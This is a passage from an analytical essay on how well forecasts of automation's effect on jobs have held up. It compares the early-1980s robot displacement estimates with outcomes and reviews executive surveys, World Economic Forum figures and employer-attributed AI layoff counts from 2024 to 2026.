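Official projections capture automation's effects fairly well in occupations where it has been under way for a long time. In the 2014–24 evaluation, the BLS projection of production workers' share of employment was off by 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.84 for a forecast that assumed equal growth across occupations. For office and administrative workers, the errors were 1.44 and 2.07 points. Lag in the projections is therefore most likely to cause errors when a technology is new, as AI is now.

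The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says its assumption about the pace of technological change has generally held up, partly because employers and workers take time to work out how to use new tools. It also says AI has raised the prospect of faster progress than in the past, but it still adjusts its projections only where the evidence is convincing. In a technical note, the BLS explains that it prefers historical relationships to highly speculative adjustments, and that it issues new projections every year to take in new data.

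## Forecasts of robots and computers replacing workers, 1960s to 1990

In the early 1980s, industrial robots were too new to show up in the employment data that the BLS uses for its projections. Other forecasters used different methods to estimate how many American jobs robots would displace by 1990, and their estimates ranged from 100,000 to many millions.

Forecasters had very few robots to study. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) put the US total at nearly 5,500 at the end of 1981, while the Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association, put it at 4,700. A typical robot was a programmable mechanical arm without sight or touch. It repeated a fixed series of movements and failed if a part arrived in the wrong position. Factories used robots mostly for welding, spray painting and loading parts into machines.

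### Two ways to estimate displacement

Robert Ayres and Steven Miller, of Carnegie-Mellon University, sent a survey to every member firm of the Robot Institute, and 16 answered. For each occupation, the firms estimated the percentage of jobs that robots like those already on sale could do (Level I) and the percentage that the next generation of robots, with rudimentary senses, could do (Level II). The answers varied widely. For welders, the Level I estimates ran from 10% to 60%.

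In *Robotics and the Conservation of Human Resources*, Ayres and Miller (1982) applied the average survey answers to the nearly 5 million craft workers, machine operators and labourers in metalworking. Level I robots could in theory replace 16% of them, or about 800,000, and Level II robots 40%, or about 2 million. Extending the percentages to similar jobs in the rest of manufacturing gave 1.5 million and 4 million, out of 10.4 million workers. These are estimates of technical potential, and the survey resembles a small, early exposure index. Ayres and Miller wrote that the displacement would take at least 20 years and some of it would never happen.

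Their totals differ between publications. In a magazine article they gave 1 million and 3 million, out of 8 million operators. In that article they also thought it conceivable that robots would replace almost all factory operatives by 2025, but in the journal article they gave a date of about 2010. Anyone checking the forecasts has to decide which version to test.

Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt, of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research body in Michigan, started from how many robots firms were likely to buy. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, interviewed robot makers and corporate users, and collected sales forecasts and the car makers' published plans. They then calculated:

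jobs displaced = robots in use × workers replaced per shift × shifts per day

The people Hunt and Hunt interviewed agreed that one robot replaced about one worker per shift, since robots were no faster than people. Hunt and Hunt assumed two shifts, because a robot rarely paid for itself on one and most factories did not run three. Each robot would therefore displace two jobs. They expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990, which would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or at most 1% of manufacturing employment. They also expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs, more than half of them for technicians and engineers.

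The two methods can be compared for the same four kinds of work:

| Occupation | Ayres and Miller: share of jobs that existing robots could do | Hunt and Hunt: share displaced by 1990, all manufacturing | Hunt and Hunt: share displaced by 1990, car industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 44% | 9–15% | 27–37% |
| Welders | 27% | 4–7% | 15–20% |
| Machine operators | 20% | 4–8% | 12–20% |
| Assemblers | 10% | 1–3% | 5–10% |

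The two methods largely agreed about which jobs were vulnerable, with painters ranked highest and assemblers lowest. They disagreed about how many workers would be displaced. Estimates of technical potential were typically three to five times the displacement that Hunt and Hunt expected. The Carnegie-Mellon percentages are much closer to Hunt and Hunt's figures for the car industry. Hunt and Hunt suspected that car firms had strongly influenced the survey's results, because it gave more weight to large employers and many of the large firms that used robots were in the car industry.

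### The figures that reached Congress and the press

Larger forecasts circulated more widely. Members of Congress heard at a hearing on robotics that the consultancy Arthur D. Little expected robots to eliminate up to 4 million jobs by 1990, and that the BLS expected some 800,000 jobs in making robots. *Newsweek* also printed the 800,000 figure. Its attribution to the BLS is doubtful, since Hunt and Hunt, who had help from the BLS projections staff, thought it unlikely that the bureau's occupational forecasts made any specific allowance for robots.

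The policy analyst Pat Choate predicted that robots and foreign competition together would displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number in services, many of them by the late 1980s. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990.

Readers could have checked these claims in 1983 against the industry's own forecasts. Hunt and Hunt pointed out that even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots by 1990. With 150,000 robots, each would have had to replace about 27 workers to reach Arthur D. Little's figure, and each would have needed ten technicians to reach Cetron and O'Toole's. A robot industry with 800,000 employees would have been larger than the American motor vehicle industry of the time.

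Some of the large figures began as estimates of technical potential. Breskin told magazine readers in *Industrial Robots* that Carnegie-Mellon researchers expected only a few million of the country's 24 million industrial jobs to remain by 2010. Ayres and Miller had written only that it was "conceivable" that robots would replace almost all factory operatives, about 8% of the workforce, by around then. Arthur D. Little's figure of 4 million also matches Ayres and Miller's total for Level II robots, though that may be a coincidence.

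### How many robots there were

The US had 37,000 industrial robots in September 1991, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). Hunt and Hunt's forecast for 1990 was too high, and so were the five others they had listed, which came from the investment analysts Laura Conigliaro and Paul Aron, the robot manufacturer Joseph Engelberger, the Robot Institute, and a panel of experts run by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers.

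| Forecaster | Robots expected by 1990 | Multiple of the 1991 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Michigan panel | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| Aron | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 |
| Robot Institute | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |

The Michigan panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions separately over several rounds to bring them to a consensus. The panel had three rounds and between 36 and 60 participants, up to 90% of them from firms that used robots. The method cannot correct a mistake that most of the experts share, and in this case robot makers, users and investors all overestimated how quickly firms would buy robots.

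Hunt and Hunt were the most cautious of the six. They discussed the obstacles at length, including a shortage of engineers, high installation costs and slow economic growth. They wrote, "We are confident this range will contain the 1990 robot population," but even its lower limit was a third too high. According to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), the Robot Institute's successor counted 53,000 robots at about the end of 1994, so American factories reached the lower limit roughly four years late. The factories had 158,000 robots by 2005, according to Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*, and probably passed the upper limit around 2000.

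Hunt and Hunt's forecast looked accurate for the first three years. Its range implied growth of 30% to 40% a year from a base of about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982. Growth of 40% would have produced about 19,200 robots by the end of 1985, and Tani's *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (1987) gives 20,000 for that year. Then the car makers, short of cash, cut their orders. GMFanuc, the largest seller of robots in the US, lost $90 million in orders, and its sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987. From the end of 1982 to the end of 1990, growth averaged about 23% a year.

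Hunt and Hunt's own book contained a growth rate that would have given a better forecast. To show that new production technology spreads slowly, they worked out how fast two earlier machines had spread. The number of digital computers in the US had grown by about 25% a year from 1961 to 1979, and the number of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, by about 12% a year in the most recent decade. If the 7,000 robots of 1982 had multiplied as fast as computers, there would have been about 42,000 by the end of 1990, only 13% above the 1991 count. The machine-tool rate gives about 17,000, less than half the actual number. Hunt and Hunt used these rates to argue against more extreme forecasts but chose a higher rate for robots, partly because of the car makers' plans.

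Extending the recent trend would have produced a much worse forecast. Tani found that the number of robots per factory worker had grown about 47% a year across six large economies and thought this would help predict the future. At that rate, the 20,000 American robots of 1985 would have become about 137,000 by 1990, assuming steady factory employment. A few years of fast growth in a new technology are a poor guide to the next five, although past trends were a strong benchmark for large occupations in the previous section's evidence.

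### How many jobs the robots displaced

If each robot displaced two jobs, 37,000 robots would have displaced about 74,000. Hunt and Hunt's range of 100,000 to 200,000 was 1.4 to 2.7 times that number, and Arthur D. Little's figure was about 54 times that number.

The figure of two jobs per robot was an assumption, and later research suggests that the total effect was larger. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared American local labour markets whose industries had adopted robots at different rates between 1990 and 2007. It estimated that each additional robot reduced national employment by about 3.3 jobs. At that rate, 37,000 robots would have eliminated about 122,000 jobs, which is within Hunt and Hunt's range. But Hunt and Hunt would have been right only because they overestimated the number of robots and underestimated the effect of each.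 The comparison is also rough, because Acemoglu and Restrepo studied a later period and measured the net effect on all employment, including jobs at other local businesses.

Ayres and Miller gave no figure for 1990, so their estimate can only be judged by how much of the potential firms had used. They estimated that Level I robots, which were already on sale in 1981, could do 1.5 million jobs. Assuming each robot did two jobs, firms had realised about 5% of that potential by 1991. By 2005, after the minimum of 20 years that Ayres and Miller had allowed, the share was about 21%, even though robots had improved a great deal.

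Forecasts of new jobs making robots were the least accurate. According to the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, the surviving American robot manufacturers employed 1,440 people in 1985 and 1,345 in 1989. The 800,000 figure was about 600 times too high, though the official count leaves out importers and the firms that installed robots. One reason is that imports had at least 62.7% of the American market by 1989. Hunt and Hunt had assumed that American manufacturers would keep their share of the market, but warned that Japanese and European competition might prove them wrong. Most of the jobs they expected were in installing and maintaining robots, which the Commerce Department did not count, so this part of their forecast remains largely untested.

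### Errors about capability, adoption and demand

Some forecasters expected too much of robots. General Motors planned to have 14,000 robots by 1990 and expected to use 5,000 of them for assembly, more than for any other task. Assembly was hard for robots that could not tell whether they had picked up the right part. Around 1990, the Commerce Department listed welding, painting and material handling among the main uses of robots in the car industry, but not assembly.

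The forecasts were too high mostly because they overestimated how widely firms would adopt robots. Limits on what robots could do explain only a small part of the error. American firms had used only a twentieth of what existing robots could do, and Japanese firms, with access to much the same technology, had 176,000 robots in 1991, almost five times as many as American firms had.

Cost was one obstacle. The engineering consultants William Tanner and William Adolfson estimated that a robot tending a machine cost $55,000 in the early 1980s, but the whole installation, including conveyors, safety equipment, programming and lost production, cost $125,000. Falling robot prices therefore made less difference than buyers expected. Firms also wanted their money back within two or three years, according to the Michigan panel. The Commerce Department adds that early American robots were often too complicated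 and did not work well with older factory machinery.

The Commerce Department also blames cheap labour for the slower adoption of robots in the US. It argues that Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of workers, while American manufacturers could hire people for less than a robot cost. The evidence for this is mixed. Tani compared eight countries in 1984 and found that, excluding the US, those with higher wages had more robots per worker. American wages were the highest in dollars, at $9.19 an hour against $6.82 in Japan, yet the US had only about a seventh as many robots per worker as Japan. Tani thought the strong dollar that year might explain the exception.

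Forecasters made larger errors by misjudging demand than by misjudging robots. According to Tani, US manufacturing employment fell by 2.6 million, from 21.0 million in 1979 to 18.4 million in 1983. The US had about 9,400 robots by then. Even if firms had installed all of them during those four years and each had displaced two workers, robots would account for less than 1% of the fall. General Motors laid off about 140,000 workers in the early 1980s because of weak sales, a poor economy and imports, while its plan for 14,000 robots implied the loss of 28,000 jobs by 1990.

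A good forecast of robots' effect on jobs helps little if the forecast of demand is wrong, as an exercise by Hunt and Hunt shows. They took the BLS projections of manufacturing employment for 1980–90, subtracted the jobs they expected robots to displace, and still got growth of 14% to 23%, or roughly 3 to 5 million jobs. They warned that this was not a serious forecast, because the BLS had made its projections before the full depth of the car industry's slump was clear. Manufacturing employment in 1990 was a little over a million lower than in 1980. The BLS projections were therefore too high by at least about 4 million jobs, more than 50 times the number that robots had displaced.

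The BLS did better on total employment. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in the early 1980s that the BLS expected up to 31% more jobs in 1990 than in 1978, and unemployment of 4% to 6%. Employment grew by about a quarter, and unemployment averaged 5.6% in 1990. Riche (1982), a BLS economist, had argued that employment could keep rising as new electronic technology spread faster, as long as the economy grew. That was right about the total, but the growth did not protect workers such as machine operators in Detroit.

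### Warnings made in recessions

The fears of the early 1960s also grew out of two US recessions, a deep one in 1957–58 and another in 1960–61. Many people blamed automation for the slow recovery. The economist Walter Buckingham wrote that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would probably never return to making cars, partly because machines had taken their jobs. Employment in the car industry reached new peaks in the mid-1960s and its all-time peak in 1978.

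Others thought numerically controlled machine tools threatened machinists' jobs. The tools went on sale in the mid-1950s, but 25 years later they made up only 3% to 4% of all metal-cutting machine tools. Many small firms found them too expensive, and the tools had little advantage except for high-precision work or medium-sized batches. Here forecasters overestimated how widely the technology could be applied as well as how fast it would spread.

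The best-known warning of the early 1980s came from Wassily Leontief, winner of the 1973 Nobel prize in economics. In *Scientific American* in September 1982, he argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle, but computers were taking over mental work, first simple and then increasingly complex. He therefore expected human labour to lose its place as the main factor of production. He also saw unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next, and elsewhere compared workers to the horses that farmers replaced with tractors.

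The unemployment rate was above 10% when the article appeared and stayed there until June 1983. As the Conversable Economist blog points out, it has since fallen to 5.5% or lower in several periods, so the trend Leontief saw did not continue. The blog's author thinks Leontief was right about growing income inequality and shrinking opportunities for less-skilled workers. Leontief gave no date for the decline of human labour, so nobody can check that part of his warning.

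According to the same blog, Leontief said little about the new industries and jobs that technology can create. This omission is hard to avoid because nobody can list the tasks of jobs that do not exist yet.

The pessimists were right that factory work would decline. American manufacturing employed about 11.5 million people in 2010, millions fewer than in 1990 but far more than the few million industrial jobs that Breskin's readers had been told to expect. Robots account for a modest part of the decline. The number in use rose by about 121,000 between 1991 and 2005, which comes to about 400,000 lost jobs at 3.3 per robot.

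Hunt and Hunt expected job losses to fall mainly on people who had not yet been hired. They thought that normal turnover would let firms cut jobs without many layoffs, even in the car industry, and that young and less-educated people would find "more and more factory gates closed". They expected robots to eliminate semi-skilled and unskilled jobs, and most of the new jobs to require at least two years of college.

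### Which forecasts people remember

The forecasts that people still quote from this period are unrepresentative, because newspapers and magazines repeated striking numbers more than dull ones, and later writers looked for predictions that had gone badly wrong. Hunt and Hunt included Choate's forecast of 10 to 15 million displaced workers and the forecast of 800,000 robot builders in their book as examples of exaggeration. They remarked that their own conclusion, that the effect would be gradual, might not make headlines.

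A fairer sample would be a set of forecasts collected before the outcome was known. The six forecasts of the robot population come close. Hunt and Hunt chose the five besides their own because people in the industry often quoted and respected them, although they left out some private market studies that tended to be optimistic. Judging the forecasters of the early 1980s by Arthur D. Little's figure alone would suggest that they were wrong by a factor of more than 50, but the six forecasts were wrong by factors of between 1.4 and 4.1, all in the same direction.

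## Executive surveys: what firms expected and what they then did

Hunt and Hunt made the most accurate of the six robot forecasts after interviewing firms that built robots and firms that bought them. Central banks and business organisations now ask similar questions about AI in surveys of thousands of executives. Forecasters in the early 1980s overestimated both the spread of robots and the loss of jobs. In the few resulting AI forecasts that have come due so far, executives overestimated layoffs but underestimated the use of AI.

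### What to check in a survey

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked standing panels of executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. Central banks run three of the panels and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. The American and British organisers recruit members by telephone, check their jobs and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues consider the lack of payment an advantage, because paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives can attract impostors, who in the worst cases make up 80% of respondents.

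Estimates of AI use also depend on how researchers weight firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of American firms used AI in late 2025, while the Census Bureau's business survey gave 18%. One reason for the gap is that Yotzov and colleagues weighted firms by number of staff, whereas the Census Bureau's figure counts all firms equally.

Researchers can ask executives about their own firm or about the whole economy. Answers about their own firm are usually more useful, because executives have no special knowledge of national employment. But adding up those answers leaves out firms that don't exist yet and any jobs that AI creates elsewhere by raising demand, as Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge.

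The surveys' forecasts cover periods from six months to five years. Most executives can consult a plan when forecasting six months ahead, but their five-year forecasts are opinions about technology, much like those of the public, though informed by better knowledge of the business.

Official statistics don't count the jobs AI displaces, so researchers can check a survey's forecast only by later asking similar firms what happened. Even a well-designed follow-up compares one set of executives' estimates with another, because executives have to guess how many people their firm would have employed without AI.

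### The New York Fed's surveys

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run the clearest test so far. Every August since 2024, it has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey what they did because of AI in the past six months. In 2024 and 2025, it also published what they expected to do in the next six. The bank's economists reported the results on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, in *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). Except in the last row, the percentages below are based only on service firms that used AI or planned to.

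| Because of AI, service firms | Expected, August 2024 | Reported, August 2025 | Expected, August 2025 | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 12% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer people | not asked | 12% | nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hired more people | 19% | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrained workers | 53% | just over 33% | nearly 50% | just over 33% |
| Used AI (share of all service firms) | 32% | 40% | 44% | 61% |

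Executives expected far more layoffs than firms later reported. They also overestimated how much retraining they would do and, in 2024, how many people they would hire. Because they overestimated hiring as well as layoffs, a likelier explanation than pessimism about jobs is that plans of every kind took longer than executives expected or were never carried out.

Executives' layoff forecasts were less accurate both times than assuming that the previous year's reported figure would repeat. In August 2024, 10% of the service firms using AI said they had laid people off in the previous six months. Repeating that figure for 2025 would have been 9 points too high, while the executives' forecast was 11 points too high. Repeating the 1% reported in 2025 would have been 3 points too low for 2026, while the executives' forecast was 9 points too high. On reduced hiring, repeating the reported 12% would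 have missed by 3 points, while the executives missed by about 9.

The executives predicted their own use of AI more accurately than a forecast of no change, though they underestimated the increase. In 2024 they expected use to rise by 7 points in six months, and it rose by 15 points in twelve, close to the pace they had predicted. In 2025 they expected a rise of 4 points in six months, and use rose by 21 points over the year.

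Three features of the surveys make this record less conclusive than it looks. The most serious is that the forecasts and the later reports cover different months. Executives surveyed in August 2025 gave forecasts through about February 2026, while those surveyed in August 2026 reported on the months since about February. A firm that cut staff in November 2025, as planned, could therefore truthfully report no layoffs in August 2026. This could explain the whole gap only if layoffs were concentrated in the autumn and winter two years running and then mostly stopped, which seems unlikely but is possible.

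The groups also differ, because the expectations come from firms that planned to use AI and the reports come from firms that had used it, many of which had not planned to a year earlier. Converting the figures to shares of all service firms reduces this problem. In August 2025, 44% of service firms planned to use AI and 13% of those expected layoffs, or about 5.7% of all service firms. A year later, 61% had used AI and 4% of those reported layoffs, or about 2.4% of all service firms. The expected share was still more than twice the reported share.

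The same conversion, to shares of all service firms, changes the result for reduced hiring. The executives' forecasts implied that 10% to 11% of all service firms would use AI and hold back on hiring (nearly a quarter of the 44% expected to use AI). About 9% did (15% of the 61% that used it). The executives overestimated how often firms using AI would hold back on hiring but underestimated how many firms would use AI, and the two errors largely cancelled out. A forecaster who lowered the executives' estimate because executives always exaggerate would have ended up too low.

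The surveys are also limited by their small samples and their focus on one region. Only a quarter of service firms used AI in 2024, so the 10% of those users that reported layoffs were about one service firm in forty, and a few answers could have moved the figure substantially. The region has many finance and business services firms, which use AI more than most. None of its manufacturers expected layoffs in the 2024 and 2025 surveys, and none reported any. In 2025, between 10% and 15% of the manufacturers expected to hire because of AI, but none had done so by August 2026.

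A forecaster could discount new survey forecasts by the gap between what firms expected and what they later reported, but two survey rounds from one region are weak evidence for the size of that discount. The percentages are also shares of firms, not of jobs. At the median service firm using AI in 2026, only 17% of workers used it.

### How well executives forecast sales and staffing

Executives have a much longer record on ordinary business forecasts. Every quarter, members of the American and British panels behind *Firm Data on AI* forecast their firm's sales and employment growth over the next year, and a year later the researchers compare the forecasts with what happened. The American data go back to 2014 and the British data to 2017.

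Yotzov and colleagues plot actual growth against expected growth for some 36,000 sales forecasts and 41,000 employment forecasts. The slope of the line is 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment. If one firm expects its staff to grow by 10% and another expects no change, the first firm's staff will on average grow by about 4.7 percentage points more than the second's. The slope would be 1 if expected differences appeared in full, and 0 if firms that expected faster growth did not, on average, grow any faster.

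Yotzov and colleagues call these forecasts accurate and cite them as a reason to trust what the same executives expect from AI. The forecasts are clearly informative, but executives who expected unusual growth or decline typically saw about half of it. Their forecasts were too extreme, while the BLS's projections for occupations tend to stay too close to the average. Some of the shortfall may come from careless answers, since random errors in the forecasts also flatten the line relating actual to expected growth. The slope of that line describes differences between firms, so executives as a group could still be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

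The researchers also show that the growth their panels report has followed national output and employment through the pandemic and the recovery. They first adjusted the panel figures to have the same average and variability as the official ones, so the match shows that the panels captured the timing of booms and slumps. The comparison covers past growth rather than firms' expectations.

Forecasting AI's effect on headcount is harder than forecasting next year's headcount. The horizon is three years instead of one, and executives have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changes headcount. They regularly predict headcount and find out whether they were right, but few have ever had to predict how a new technology alone would change it.

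### The surveys of 2026

*Firm Data on AI* surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected the number of employees in their own business over the past three years. For the next three years, 63% expected no effect, 18% expected a cut of less than 5%, 8% expected a larger cut, and the rest expected AI to add staff. On average they expected a loss of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. American employees who answered the same question expected AI to add 0.5% to their employers' staff.

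The average depends on the five answers the researchers offered executives and the number they assigned to each. They counted a small change as 2.5% and a change of more than 5% as 7.5%. The 8% of firms expecting large cuts therefore contribute 0.6 points to the expected loss, more than the 18% expecting small ones. If the large cuts averaged 15%, the overall loss would be about 1.3% instead of 0.7%.

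Yotzov and colleagues' second choice was to weight each country's result by the number of executives who answered, so Germany and Britain each counted for more than the US. American executives expected a 1.2% loss of jobs. Of the 163 million US jobs in the official occupational statistics for 2019, that is nearly 2 million, more than the total for all four countries. For a single country, its own result is the better figure to use.

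In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the turn of the year they expected 1.4%, perhaps because they had learned something about the technology or because the surge in news coverage had influenced them. They estimated that AI had reduced employment by only 0.14% over the previous three years, a tenth of the new forecast. Two thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people, so most of it would not appear in layoff counts.

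Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run a separate survey of American finance chiefs. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, analysed 734 responses from the end of 2025. Most came from the survey's regular panel, and the rest from members of a finance executives' association, companies connected with Nasdaq, and Duke alumni. When asked which roles AI would replace, half of the firms said none, 44% named at least some, and 6% were unsure. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs.

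The survey's result depends heavily on how the answers are averaged. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), published by Baslandze and colleagues in March, put the average effect on employment in 2026 close to zero. Their May paper weighted firms by number of employees and adjusted the sample to match the economy, which gave the loss of 502,000 jobs. Both figures are right for what they measure. Large firms, with 500 or more workers, expected AI to cut their staff by 0.7% to 0.8%, while smaller firms expected little change or a slight increase. There are many more small firms, but the large ones employ a great many people.

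The estimated loss of 502,000 jobs has a wide margin of error, with a range of about 262,000 to 741,000. Finance and highly skilled services account for about three quarters of the loss. For manufacturing, construction and low-skilled services, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

Executives in the survey said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of its effects on revenue and employment together imply a gain of only about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the figures differ because the benefits take time to appear as revenue. Executives may also find it hard to judge what AI has done to their firm, in which case their answers about jobs are uncertain too.

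American executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected a 1.2% loss of jobs over three years, or about 0.4% a year, which is close to the finance chiefs' forecast for 2026. The agreement is encouraging, though the Atlanta Fed took part in both surveys and they share much of their method. Neither forecast can be checked against total employment, because ordinary economic changes move employment by much more than 0.4%. The most practical test of the finance chiefs' forecast is to ask the same firms after 2026 how many jobs AI replaced. The finance chiefs also expected routine clerical workers' share of their workforce to fall by about 2.2 percentage points by 2028, which would be easier to check because payroll records could show it.

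### The World Economic Forum's 85 million jobs

In the best-known forecast from an executive survey, the World Economic Forum reported in 2020 that a new division of labour between people and machines might displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and create 97 million. According to the Forum's *Forecasts for Labour Market Evolution in 2020-2025*, the companies surveyed expected, on average, that roles becoming redundant would fall from 15.4% of their staff to 9% by 2025, and that emerging roles would grow from 7.8% to 13.5%. The Forum then extended these answers to 15 industries in 26 economies.

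The Forum's extrapolation from percentages to job totals is hard to reconstruct. A fall of 6.4 points that equals 85 million jobs implies a workforce of about 1.3 billion, while a rise of 5.7 points that equals 97 million jobs implies about 1.7 billion. The Forum must have weighted the two sets of answers differently, perhaps by industry or country. With a single workforce of 1.3 billion, the same answers would have produced about 76 million new jobs and a net loss, so the net gain in the headline depended on the method of extrapolation.

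The employers' answers also look extreme compared with past changes in employment. A fall from 15.4% to 9% means that redundant roles would lose about 42% of their share of jobs in five years, or about 66% in a decade at the same rate. In Handel's figures for the US between 1999 and 2018, occupations that shrank by at least half per decade held only 1% of jobs. Companies may have been thinking of narrower roles than official occupations, and narrow categories can shrink faster. Still, comparing the survey with that base rate in 2020 would have given reason to doubt it.

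The Forum's 2018 report forecast that 75 million jobs would be displaced and 133 million created by 2022 across 20 economies. That is about 19 million jobs displaced a year, compared with 17 million in the later report. The expected net gain fell much more, from 58 million to 12 million, mainly because the later report forecast fewer new jobs. The reports covered different periods and sets of countries, and the pandemic began between them, so the change does not reflect only a shift in employers' views.

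Nobody can check the World Economic Forum's forecast of 85 million displaced jobs, because its headline also allowed for total employment to rise. A rise would be consistent with the forecast, but also with machines displacing nobody.

The Forum's list of shrinking occupations is more useful, because it can be compared with official counts. It includes data entry clerks, secretaries, bookkeeping and payroll clerks, accountants and auditors, assembly and factory workers, and managers of business services. A scorer would have to match each occupation to official occupation codes, which is easy for accountants but difficult for factory workers, who fall under dozens of codes. The list gives no rates of decline, so the fairest score is the share of listed occupations that grew more slowly than average.

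Some of these forecasts were easy to make. The number of data entry keyers in the US had been shrinking for years, so extending the trend would have predicted a further fall. Accountants and auditors are a better test because their numbers were not obviously falling. The BLS survey of employers counted about 1.3 million of them in the US in 2020 and more than 1.4 million in 2023, so the forecast was wrong there for at least the first three years. The Forum noted that its list largely matched both its 2018 list and research on automation, but this is weak support because executives could have read the same research.

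### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Some executives have publicly attributed job cuts they have already decided on to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts each month and has tracked those attributed to AI since 2023. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025 and for more than twice as many in the first seven months of 2026. The 2026 total had reached 142,393 by the end of November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

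The monthly figures vary greatly. Those in the next table are the differences between successive running totals that Challenger and the press published, so they don't include any later revisions.

| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | 49,135 | 300,749 | 16% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
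| August–October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

A few large companies can dominate a month's cuts, so the fall to a fifth between June and October and the recovery in November do not reflect similar changes in how useful AI was. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most for that industry since at least 2012, and that Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state. A forecast extrapolated from May would have been far too high for the autumn, and one extrapolated from October would have been far too low for November.

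The count also combines cuts scheduled for the near future with later ones (CME Group, 2026). Procter & Gamble's plan runs for four years, so many of the jobs may go in 2028 or 2029, or through retirement. An announcement is itself a forecast, because companies can revise their plans.

The finance chiefs forecast 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026. If a third of that reduction came from existing workers leaving, the proportion British executives expected, about 167,000 workers would leave. By November, Challenger had counted 142,000 AI cuts announced by employers. The two figures are similar in size partly by luck, because Challenger counts gross cuts, including those planned for later years, while the finance chiefs estimated a net change that includes firms adding staff. Both figures also depend on executives' own view of what AI caused.

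Executives have several reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, describes some in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return, and cutting staff is the quickest way to produce one. Some companies in Ma's research laid people off before investing in AI, to free up money for it. The planned spending on AI caused those layoffs, but the lost jobs don't count as displacement because AI had not yet taken over the work.

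A plan to reorganise around AI may also sound better to investors than falling sales, but Ma and colleagues found that share-price returns around AI-related layoff announcements averaged close to zero. The payments company Block, whose shares jumped, was an exception. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

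Total announced job cuts fell by 41% in the first 11 months of 2026, partly because government cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% over the same period. These figures are consistent with AI replacing more people in an otherwise calm labour market, but also with employers starting to blame AI for cuts they would previously have put down to restructuring.

Other incentives lower the count. Ma found that comments about AI on the job-review site Glassdoor were much more negative than reviews in general, and that firms whose employees felt worse about AI tended to be less productive. A manager who wants staff to use AI therefore has a reason not to blame it for layoffs. More important, firms that leave posts empty have no layoffs to announce. Among service firms using AI in the New York Fed's 2026 survey, nearly four times as many had hired fewer people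 because of it as had laid anyone off.

Executives have less reason to impress investors or reassure staff when they answer a central bank's questionnaire, so either motive should distort surveys less. Surveys also cover firms that did nothing, which a count of announcements leaves out. Challenger's figures can show that more employers are giving AI as a reason for layoffs, and in which industries, but not how common AI layoffs are among all firms that use it.

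Unemployment claims offer a check that does not depend on employers' statements. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* reports that researchers in California found no statewide surge through May 2026 in claims from workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. California accounts for about a fifth of the job cuts that employers announced nationally in 2026, so a large wave of AI layoffs should have shown up there. But workers whose employers announced cuts in May, the peak month for AI-related cuts, would mostly have filed later. Graduates who never got a first job would usually not qualify for benefits, so they would not appear in the claims.

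## Opinion polls and workers' fears of losing their own jobs

Pollsters have asked the public about machines and work since at least the 1960s, though most people, unlike executives, have no staffing plan to consult. Some pollsters ask what will happen to jobs in general, and others ask people about their own job. The answers differ so much that a forecaster has to know which question produced a headline figure.

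### Other people's jobs and one's own

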